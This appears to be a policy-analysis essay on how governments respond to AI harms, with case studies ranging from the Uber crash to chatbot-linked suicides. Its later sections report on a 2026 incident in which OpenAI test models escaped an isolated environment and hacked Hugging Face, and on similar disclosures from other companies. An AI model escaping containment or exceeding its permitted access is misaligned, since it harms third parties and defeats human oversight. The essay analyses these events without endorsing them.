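On the day after the ambulance failure, a forecaster could be fairly confident that it would get attention in the country where it happened, since it has all the features of a potential focusing event. The forecaster should expect much less attention from the head of government of a neighbouring country. Forty deaths in an accident abroad are far below Alexandrova's threshold for counting disasters, and European leaders ignored almost all the disasters that met it.

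The civil servant would find no figure in this research for the chance of a new law. The closest study, by Nohrstedt and colleagues, compared reported progress across whole countries over several years. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) lists conditions that help turn awareness into new policy: media attention, importance to much of the public, groups campaigning on the subject, and existing policy ideas. The event can bring media attention and make the subject important to the public, but the groups and ideas have to be there already, so she would do better to ask who has a draft and who supports it than to wait for the final death toll.

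She should also wait before recording a failure if nothing passes. Warnement argues that researchers need to follow a series of events, because lawmakers often respond to a disaster by adopting proposals made after an earlier one. Her example is the aviation security law that followed September 2001. Warnement was proposing a study and had no results, but that example is well documented. A testing law that parliament rejects after the ambulance failure might likewise pass after the next failure.

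## What followed the AI harms of 2018 to early 2026

Journalists have reported far more AI harms than legislatures have acted on. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of press reports about harms and near misses, indexed more than 1,200 incidents between its launch in November 2020 and October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) used the database to study how AI systems hurt people. The database can't show how often a harm leads to a law, because its entries seldom cover what governments did afterwards. A more practical method is to take a few harms that governments acted on, trace each one to a rule in force, and then look for similar harms after which little happened.

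### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Investigators from the NTSB, the federal board that looks into transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of where she had been each time the label changed. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, but it held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system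 that Volvo had built into the car. The employee was looking down for about five of the last six seconds.

Few AI harms have been more clearly attributed. Arizona also had an easy way to respond, because companies tested there with the governor's permission. Under a 2015 executive order, a company only needed someone who could direct the car if necessary, from inside it or elsewhere. State bodies had collected no safety data, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, although Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, most of them minor. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after Herzberg's death. On 26 March, eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's self-driving tests in Arizona with immediate effect, but the suspension didn't apply to other companies.

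When Herzberg died, Congress was already considering a bill that would have loosened the rules for driverless cars. The House had passed its version in September 2017. The Senate version, which never reached a vote, would have let each manufacturer sell up to 100,000 vehicles exempt from some safety standards. Reason's *The Senate's Driverless Car Bill Is Broadly Deregulatory and Promisingly Bipartisan*, an opinion piece that favoured the bill, argues that the crash made cautious senators more cautious. But Senator Dianne Feinstein had declared her opposition in December 2017, three months before the crash. The Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (2021) attributes the bill's failure to concerns about overriding state laws and about the number of exemptions. The crash probably strengthened existing opposition, and if so, its main effect in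 Congress was to help block the bill.

Nobody had a stricter bill ready, and Herzberg's family did not become campaigners because they settled with Uber within two weeks. The NTSB led the push for federal action. In November 2019 it recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, require developers to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary. It also wanted states to make developers apply before any road test, with a plan for managing risk and inattentive drivers (Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2019). The board can only make recommendations, and NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary.

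In June 2021, more than three years after the Uber crash, NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) created a federal duty for companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, the serious ones within a day. The order also covers driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, so it applies to far more than test cars like Uber's. NHTSA wrote that finding defects "does not and should not wait for injuries or deaths to occur". The agency had had the power to demand this information all along. The Uber crash may have had little to do with the timing, since two men had died in a Tesla in Texas that April and a new administration had taken office in January.

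A duty to report crashes is much lighter than a duty to build cars that avoid them. In February 2026 a House panel advanced another driverless-car bill by 12 votes to 11, and its sponsor said no federal framework existed, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. That July, NHTSA was still only planning to ask for comments on how driverless cars should behave on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links this plan to recent incidents in which Waymo's robotaxis drove through construction zones at speed and failed to stop for school buses.

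### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to stay home. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, put a binding rule into force 18 days later.

The FCC could move this fast because it was applying a law from 1991. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and the FCC only had to decide whether an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. It had started asking about this in November 2023, two months before the fake call. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024) suggests that the chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, was responding to the New Hampshire calls and to comments from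 26 state attorneys general. She announced a proposal on 31 January. The commissioners adopted it on 2 February and published it on 8 February as the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), with immediate effect.

The commissioners had voted before New Hampshire's attorney general publicly named a Texas company as the source of the calls on 6 February. They needed to know that the voice was artificial, which was obvious once the White House denied that Biden had recorded it, but not who had made it. The man behind the calls turned out to be Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's primary rivals. He said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The FCC later fined him $6 million under another existing law, which forbids falsifying caller ID, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him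 of criminal charges.

*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that robocalls with AI voices are legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls. This corrects the FCC's news release, which announced that the agency had made AI voices in robocalls illegal. Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA* explains that callers now need prior consent, that people who receive illegal calls can sue, and that the FCC can fine offenders.

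The ruling didn't cover a fake Biden in a television advertisement or an online video. In July 2024 the FCC proposed that broadcasters disclose the use of AI in political advertisements, but it didn't adopt the rule before the election. In September the Federal Election Commission decided not to write new rules on AI in campaigns. That election year, the scare produced a binding rule only for telephone calls, where a new interpretation of an old statute was enough.

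### Sexual deepfakes, from schools to Grok

People began using AI to put women's faces into pornography in about 2017. The early victims were mostly actresses. Virginia and California passed the first state laws on the practice in 2019. Cheap "nudify" apps then made it easy for schoolchildren to do the same. Hoffmann found dozens of such incidents in the database, and nearly all the victims were women and girls.

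In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, circulated fake nude pictures of her. Snapchat failed to take them down for almost a year, and Berry and her mother took the case to Senator Ted Cruz's office. Cruz, who said their visit inspired the bill (Fortune, 2025), introduced the Take It Down Act with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote before the session ended, so the senators had to reintroduce it in January 2025. Melania Trump lobbied for it on Capitol Hill in March, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

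The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The criminal part applied immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, according to Orrick's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* (2025). The removal requirement, which Berry had needed most, came into force two years and seven months after the pictures appeared.

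Many states had acted before Congress did. By Orrick's count, almost forty already had some law against online abuse, though FOX 13 News' *Pres. Trump signs 'Take It Down' Act bill* cites a congresswoman's figure of only twenty with laws that explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. State laws mostly punished the person who shared an image, and a 1996 federal statute largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so a victim who wanted a picture removed needed Congress to act. Ortutay (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *President Trump signs Take It Down Act, addressing nonconsensual deepfakes*, that critics thought the Act's wording was too broad and feared that platforms would censor lawful speech.

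The Act covers images that people publish but not the programs that make them. This gap mattered in January 2026, when users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, digitally undress women and children in photographs and post the results in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. The same company owned X and Grok, so the developer was easy to identify. Indonesia and Malaysia used existing powers over websites to block Grok within about two weeks of the first wave of reports. X also restricted the feature.

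Britain already had a suitable law that was not yet in force. Parliament had made it an offence in 2025 to create such an image without consent, but ministers hadn't set a start date. They brought the offence into force within weeks of the scandal. The European Union had no equivalent provision, but it was already considering a bill that could include one. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed amending the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, mainly to postpone some of its duties. Legislators added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The amended law entered into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal. Although the law tightened the rules on the harm behind the scandal, it also delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the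 earliest.

### Two teenagers and their chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Few people outside his family knew of the connection until his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October, so her lawsuit was effectively the event that politicians could respond to.

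Three months later, on 30 January 2025, California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. Garcia appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings. The second death came in April 2025, while the bill was pending. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died after long conversations about suicide with ChatGPT, and his parents sued its developer, OpenAI, in August. Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. Both chambers passed the bill in September, with four votes against it in total. Governor Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

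Under SB 243, operators must now have a procedure for conversations about suicide that includes referring users to crisis services. They must tell minors that they are talking to a machine, remind them every three hours to take a break, and keep sexual content from them. Families can sue companies that break the rules. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. New York had put a similar, shorter requirement into its state budget in May 2025, and it applied from that November, although The Decoder (2025) calls SB 243 the first American law of its kind.

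Some child-safety groups thought California's law, SB 243, was too weak. According to Built In, they preferred AB 1064, which would have stopped companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. The two deaths could have been cited equally in support of either bill, but the one that became law let companies keep selling their chatbots and required them to add safeguards.

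Unusually, the chat records show exactly what each system wrote, so a legislator can quote them at a hearing. It is harder to establish whether the chatbots caused the deaths, and OpenAI has denied responsibility in court. Legislators evidently didn't feel they had to settle that question before acting. Courts could already hear claims about defective products, and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, could already demand information from companies. It opened an inquiry into seven of them in September 2025. But lawsuits take years and bind only the parties, so states still had a reason to write rules.

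### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The case with the largest political consequences here had no particular day on which the public saw the harm happen. For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as having cheated on childcare benefits. Officials could demand back a whole year's payments over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Families lost homes and jobs, and courts placed some of the children in care.

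From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the model's output did not include reasons for the scores. Many of the parents had immigrant backgrounds. The model affected whom officials investigated, but the ruin that followed came mostly from a harsh law, a harsh interpretation of it and officials who ignored complaints.

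A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed from 2014 that many of her clients had the same story. The national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, then uncovered the facts over several years. The junior minister responsible resigned in December 2019. In July 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax office had used nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. That December a parliamentary committee reported on what it called unprecedented injustice, and Mark Rutte's whole government resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte's party won the election two months later and he stayed on as prime minister.

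The scandal drew intense attention, but the first responses were compensation of at least €30,000 for each wronged family and fines under existing data protection law. The Dutch government was slow to act on algorithms, and most of what it did had no legal force. In December 2022 it opened a public register of government algorithms, which agencies had no general legal duty to use, and in January 2023 it gave the data protection authority a coordinating role. The binding rules come from the EU's AI Act, which treats systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 after years of preparation, so the scandal can't have started it, though Dutch politicians used the case to argue for stronger protections. The EU has now postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2027.

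### Similar harms that changed little

Several of the five cases have a close match, a harm of about the same size that drew much less of a response.

- Five days after Herzberg died, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in California when his Tesla steered into a highway barrier on Autopilot. He was the car's owner and had apparently been playing a game on his phone, so Tesla could blame him. No state suspended Autopilot.
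- In 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on an app called Chai. His widow told a newspaper but kept the family's name private. A minister called the case serious, but Belgium passed no chatbot law in response.
- In November 2023, three months before Setzer, 13-year-old Juliana Peralta of Colorado died after confiding in a Character.AI chatbot. Her death had no part in the early debate, because her parents' lawsuit came only in September 2025.
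- Between 2013 and 2015 an automated system in Michigan accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and a state review later found most of the accusations wrong. No government fell. The state amended its unemployment law and eventually paid a settlement.
- In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams in front of his daughters because facial recognition software had matched him to a shoplifter. He told his story to a congressional committee in 2021. Detroit tightened its rules in 2024 to settle his lawsuit, but Congress has not restricted police use of the technology.

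These are well-known cases. Hoffmann warns that the database also contains too many attention-grabbing incidents, because it depends on journalists, and too few of the quieter kind, in which an AI system does harm simply because someone used it in the wrong setting. Some harms, such as the effect of companion chatbots on friendships, never appear as incidents. The harms that changed nothing are therefore probably more numerous than any list suggests.

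### Victims, attribution and legal power

The cases support only part of the claim that a named victim, clear attribution and an existing legal power together produce a fast but narrow rule.

| Harm | Named victim? | Clear which system was involved? | Ready legal power? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Yes | Yes | Yes, in Arizona | One company suspended in 8 days; federal crash reporting after 3 years |
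| Tesla crash | Yes | Yes, but blame disputed | Yes, federal | No prompt restriction |
| Biden call | Only the man it imitated | Clear that it was AI | Yes | Rule on phone calls in 18 days |
| School deepfakes | Yes | Often not | Not over platforms | Narrow federal law in 2025 |
| Setzer and Raine | Yes | Yes, but cause disputed | Only lawsuits and inquiries | Laws on companion chatbots in two states |
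| Belgian suicide | No | Yes, but cause disputed | None specific | No new law |
| Dutch benefits | Some parents | Model was one cause of several | Yes, data protection | Government fell; fines; no Dutch AI statute |
| Detroit arrest | Yes | Yes | None in federal hands | Local police rules only |

Having a named victim doesn't distinguish the harms that led to new policy from those that didn't. Huang and Williams were identifiable victims too, and the fastest rule followed a phone call that injured nobody. This fits the experiments on the identifiable victim effect, which found it to be weak. Garcia and Berry's mother both went to see politicians repeatedly, acting like policy entrepreneurs. The Belgian widow, who understandably wanted privacy, did not.

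Clearly attributing a harm to AI seems to help prompt a policy response, but legislators required less proof of the link than a court would. Without clear attribution in the Dutch scandal, the first remedies addressed the parts of the problem that weren't software, even though parents, journalists and members of parliament could all see the injustice.

Whether officials already had the legal power to act best explains how quickly they responded. The two quickest binding measures, in Arizona and at the FCC, needed no action by a legislature. California also used existing powers in October 2023, when it suspended the permits of the robotaxi company Cruise three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street. But officials must also be willing to use their powers. NHTSA could have demanded crash reports in 2018 but did not do so until 2021.

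Nearly all the new rules were narrow, including the slow ones. Congress took well over a year to write a law that deals only with intimate images, so speed can't explain the narrowness. An agency can rule only on what its statute covers, and a legislature can agree almost unanimously on protecting a 14-year-old from fake nudes because so few members have to give anything up. A general duty on AI developers would draw many more opponents. The broader laws of the period, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, did not arise from any single victim's case, and they took years of drafts, vetoes and amendments.

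## What followed the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its own AI systems, in an incident close to what many specialists mean by a warning shot. The company had turned down some of the usual safeguards on several models to test how well they could attack computer systems. The models were supposed to stay in an environment cut off from the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers store and share AI models. Nobody was physically harmed. Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, and that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site.

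Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in late August, attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company had used only internally. OpenAI (2026) had already said in July that it never intended to release this model and had deactivated it. Few earlier AI harms were attributed as clearly and quickly as this one, which the responsible company acknowledged within five days of the announcement.

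The breach was unusual and public enough to be a potential focusing event in Birkland's sense. But it harmed the developers who rely on Hugging Face, and few voters are among them or would have noticed anything wrong.

Anthropic, Google and Meta soon made similar disclosures, and a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, led to a parliamentary hearing. By the end of September, AI companies had admitted that their models had hacked systems including government websites, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

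### Two bills within two days

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced two bills on the most powerful AI systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to the breach and to the Commerce Department's improvised order against Anthropic in June.

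The breach can't have inspired the bill, though. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out. The bill also fits the breach badly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a test. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The bill is aimed at systems that a company offers to others, whereas OpenAI had kept the model mainly for its own use.

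A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that these models had left theirs. But in late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) still raised the question of whether the bill would cover a case like Hugging Face's. If the sponsors had drafted the bill in response to the breach, they would hardly have left that unclear.

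The other bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require reports of serious incidents and independent audits of the most powerful models. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so it could apply to a dangerous model before release. Its main sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They had developed it as part of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). That proposal existed as a draft in June, before the breach.

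Other responses also had earlier origins. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency for testing before release, Henrys notes in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. Afterwards, Warner said the breach was "precisely why we need secure testing". An Illinois law on AI audits also predates the breach.

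As in Kingdon's account, the sponsors had proposals ready, and the breach gave them a reason to hurry and an example to cite. Without it, they would probably have introduced much the same bills, perhaps a little later and with less notice. The breach apparently changed the content of one proposal. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing AI systems because of the breach, and wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

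### What companies and leaders did next

AI companies changed their practices before any government made them. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in late September after further incidents. These steps were a real sacrifice for competing companies, but each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

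In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction. Three senators were then negotiating a safety bill: Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people with knowledge of the talks, who told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive for the bill.

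If the sources were right, Coxon's warning did more to produce this bill than the breach did, even though it involved no victim. But the sources are anonymous, and Senate aides told Roll Call that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. So Coxon's resignation may have revived an old draft, much as the breach helped other old drafts. He also spoke less than two months after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test, which must have made his warning easier to believe.

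In the same week, Governor Newsom signed two California laws. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Both are binding, but their deadlines are 1 January 2028 and 1 January 2029. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, so the breach can't have prompted the bills either.

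National leaders were less willing to act. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and called the alarm about AI a "hoax". The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said AI companies could "self-police". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had a critical mass of support. Several Republican senators said they hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day. Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) reported that by 16 September the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut".

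The executive branch did make two agreements that month. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such a channel is a natural response to AI agents breaking into other people's computers, but the summit also covered trade, and the breach may have been only one reason for the agreement. On 29 September the heads of six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House that called for "layers of controls and audits" within each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it was voluntary, like his June executive order, and nobody could enforce it in court.

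The breach had a more direct effect on Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. On 10 September he told OpenAI that his subcommittee would investigate the breach, and he sent the company 16 questions. He held a hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend; the company said it had received the invitation only the Friday before. Witnesses from METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, appeared. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo asked Congress to require outside evaluation while companies are still developing a model and using it internally, which is when this breach happened.

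Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee used the hearing to talk about China. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both said the United States had to stay competitive, although Ashley Moody asked witnesses about incident reporting. Democrats wanted mandatory standards. Senators drew opposite conclusions from the same event, as Birkland's later work would predict. The argument for going faster was much the same one Trump used in May when he cancelled the signing of his executive order.

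Soon afterwards Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable. The bill is the clearest example of a federal proposal prompted by the breach and later disclosures. It also addresses a gap in existing law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that some hacking laws require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

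### No binding federal rule by December

By 1 December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, none of these bills had become law.

| Measure | Did work on it begin before the breach? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | In a House committee on 26 November |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Trahan was rewriting it; Obernolte had not agreed to the changes |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill | Partly, in an earlier bill | Text unpublished in mid-September |
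| AI Agent Accountability Act | No | Announced in October; not law |
| White House accord | No | Signed on 29 September; voluntary |
| California's two laws | Yes | Signed; main deadlines in 2028 and 2029 |

LegiScan's page for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The main dispute is over state law. The original version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan's version would override only weaker state laws, and that she might go ahead without Obernolte. In late November, some Republicans hoped to pass Obernolte's summer bill before Democrats took over the House on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article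 in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti.

Lieu also wants his bill passed before January, and he gained influence on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. But even if Congress passed the Kill Switch Act in December, companies would not have to comply immediately, because the department would first have 90 days to write the rules.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a binding rule on AI, but it concerned chips rather than the breach. The interim rule was meant to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and it came during a scandal over the chipmaker Nvidia's sales to China. The department could use its existing powers over exports, just as the FCC had used an old telephone law after the fake Biden call. No agency had such an obvious power to tell OpenAI how to contain a model under test. Trump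 maintained that the government already had "tremendous" power over AI companies, and Ohm suggested that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices might apply. But a regulator would have had to stretch that ban to cover a new situation, under a president who opposed new restrictions.

### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Some coverage treated the result as a verdict on AI. If it was, the election was the year's most important political response to AI, and it matters whether voters were responding to the breach.

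The most quoted figure comes from an NBC News exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent of voters called data centers "crucial" in their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Other accounts add the two figures and include AI in the subject. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 56 per cent called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) uses nearly the same wording.

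The difference matters because someone who is angry about a nearby data centre may have no opinion about rogue agents. Even on the broader wording, the figure doesn't distinguish between these concerns. It also doesn't show that AI decided anyone's vote, since a voter can call several issues crucial or major.

Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave a very different number. He said that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). His firm's Republican clients had a reason to play the subject down, but the two polls don't necessarily contradict each other. His voters were apparently choosing the main reason for their vote, which for most people wasn't AI. When the firm asked which industries Democrats should now crack down on, the same voters put AI companies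 and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

Voters had larger concerns. CBS News (2026) attributed the result mainly to the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump, and found that most young, Latino and women voters called the cost of living crucial to their vote. When AI came up in the campaign, it was largely over things people could see or expected to pay for. Voters in 40 of 41 local ballot contests sided against data-centre development. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had campaigned for tough policies on data centres. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists three campaign issues: job losses, electricity bills and the safety of children who use chatbots.

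Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas, Michigan and elsewhere, said the voters he heard from "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI". He said they felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control. There is little sign that voters had the breach in mind. It may have contributed to their mood, but no poll seems to have tested whether it did.

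Congress had similar priorities. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. Senators had introduced it only in September, two months after the breach, and none of the bills on rogue agents had got as far. Every senator has constituents who complain about data centres, because they raise local bills and take up local land, but hardly anyone complains to a senator about a break-in at a software company.

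The election may still affect what comes of the breach. Democrats will now choose the committee chairs and can demand documents from AI companies, and Lau and colleagues list the disclosure of safety incidents among the subjects Democrats intend to pursue. House committee leaders have already asked five companies to report serious incidents to Congress quickly, and some members of both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats have 56. Even if voters put AI on the agenda for other reasons, legislators could still work on safety incidents, so the breach could affect policy slowly and indirectly.

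### How each view reads the breach

People who think only a visible disaster will move governments can say that the breach was not one. The National Law Review, looking ahead after the election, expects that comprehensive AI legislation may remain out of reach "absent a major AI incident". It wrote this after the breach, so it apparently did not consider the breach a major incident.

Some advocates of AI regulation argue that the public would have demanded stricter rules on reporting, containment and liability, at the very least, if the AI agents had broken into a hospital, an airport or a government agency instead of another AI company. They say most people see one AI company's agents hacking another as a matter for the two companies. In their view, a hospital, airport or agency would probably have sued, and reporters would have stayed with the story. They add that the harm would not have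 had to be great, as long as ordinary people were inconvenienced.

Politicians seem to think that people are persuaded by harm to services they rely on. At a hearing on real incidents, Hawley argued for liability using hypothetical examples in which agents "crash a hospital ER" or shut down a bank. Trump would also have found it harder to use the word "hoax" if patients had been turned away from an emergency room two months earlier. But the hacked systems included government websites, which suggests that an attack on a public service isn't enough by itself, at least when the public doesn't notice it.

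The claim about mere inconvenience looks even weaker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of computers worldwide, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A House subcommittee questioned one of the company's executives that September, but Congress passed no law on how such companies must test their updates. No AI agent was involved, and people may forgive a mistake more easily than an intrusion. But WannaCry was an intrusion that reached hospitals, and the reforms that followed dealt with Britain's own defences. A breach at a hospital would very likely have drawn more attention than the one at Hugging Face. But a duty on AI developers would also have depended on what officials thought had gone wrong and on whether Republican leaders still feared China more.

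After the breach, Congress held a hearing and companies signed a voluntary accord, but no federal duty followed. Much of this fits the view that a single harm would be missed, absorbed or forgotten. But the breach made international news within a day, and OpenAI itself called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Leicht had expected near misses to draw little notice outside the field and attribution to be slow. Neither happened here, so his explanation for inaction doesn't fit this case very well. Leaders knew what had happened and whose models had done it, and the most powerful of them decided that new rules would be too great a handicap in the race with China.

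Legislators were still citing the breach and rewriting bills in November. Four months is also a short time compared with earlier cases. The drug law of 1938 came more than eight months after the first Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and the Take It Down Act came 19 months after the fake pictures of Elliston Berry. December 2026 is therefore early to call the response a failure. But the comparison offers little comfort to anyone who thinks the next incident could be much worse.

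One argument that leaders can act before a harm is that nearly everything useful in the response existed before the breach, including Lieu's draft, Obernolte and Trahan's draft and Warner's testing plan. In an article arguing for his bill, Lieu wrote that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure", and gave the June order against Anthropic as his example. California's laws, which also began well before the breach, show that a legislature can impose duties without a disaster, although slowly.

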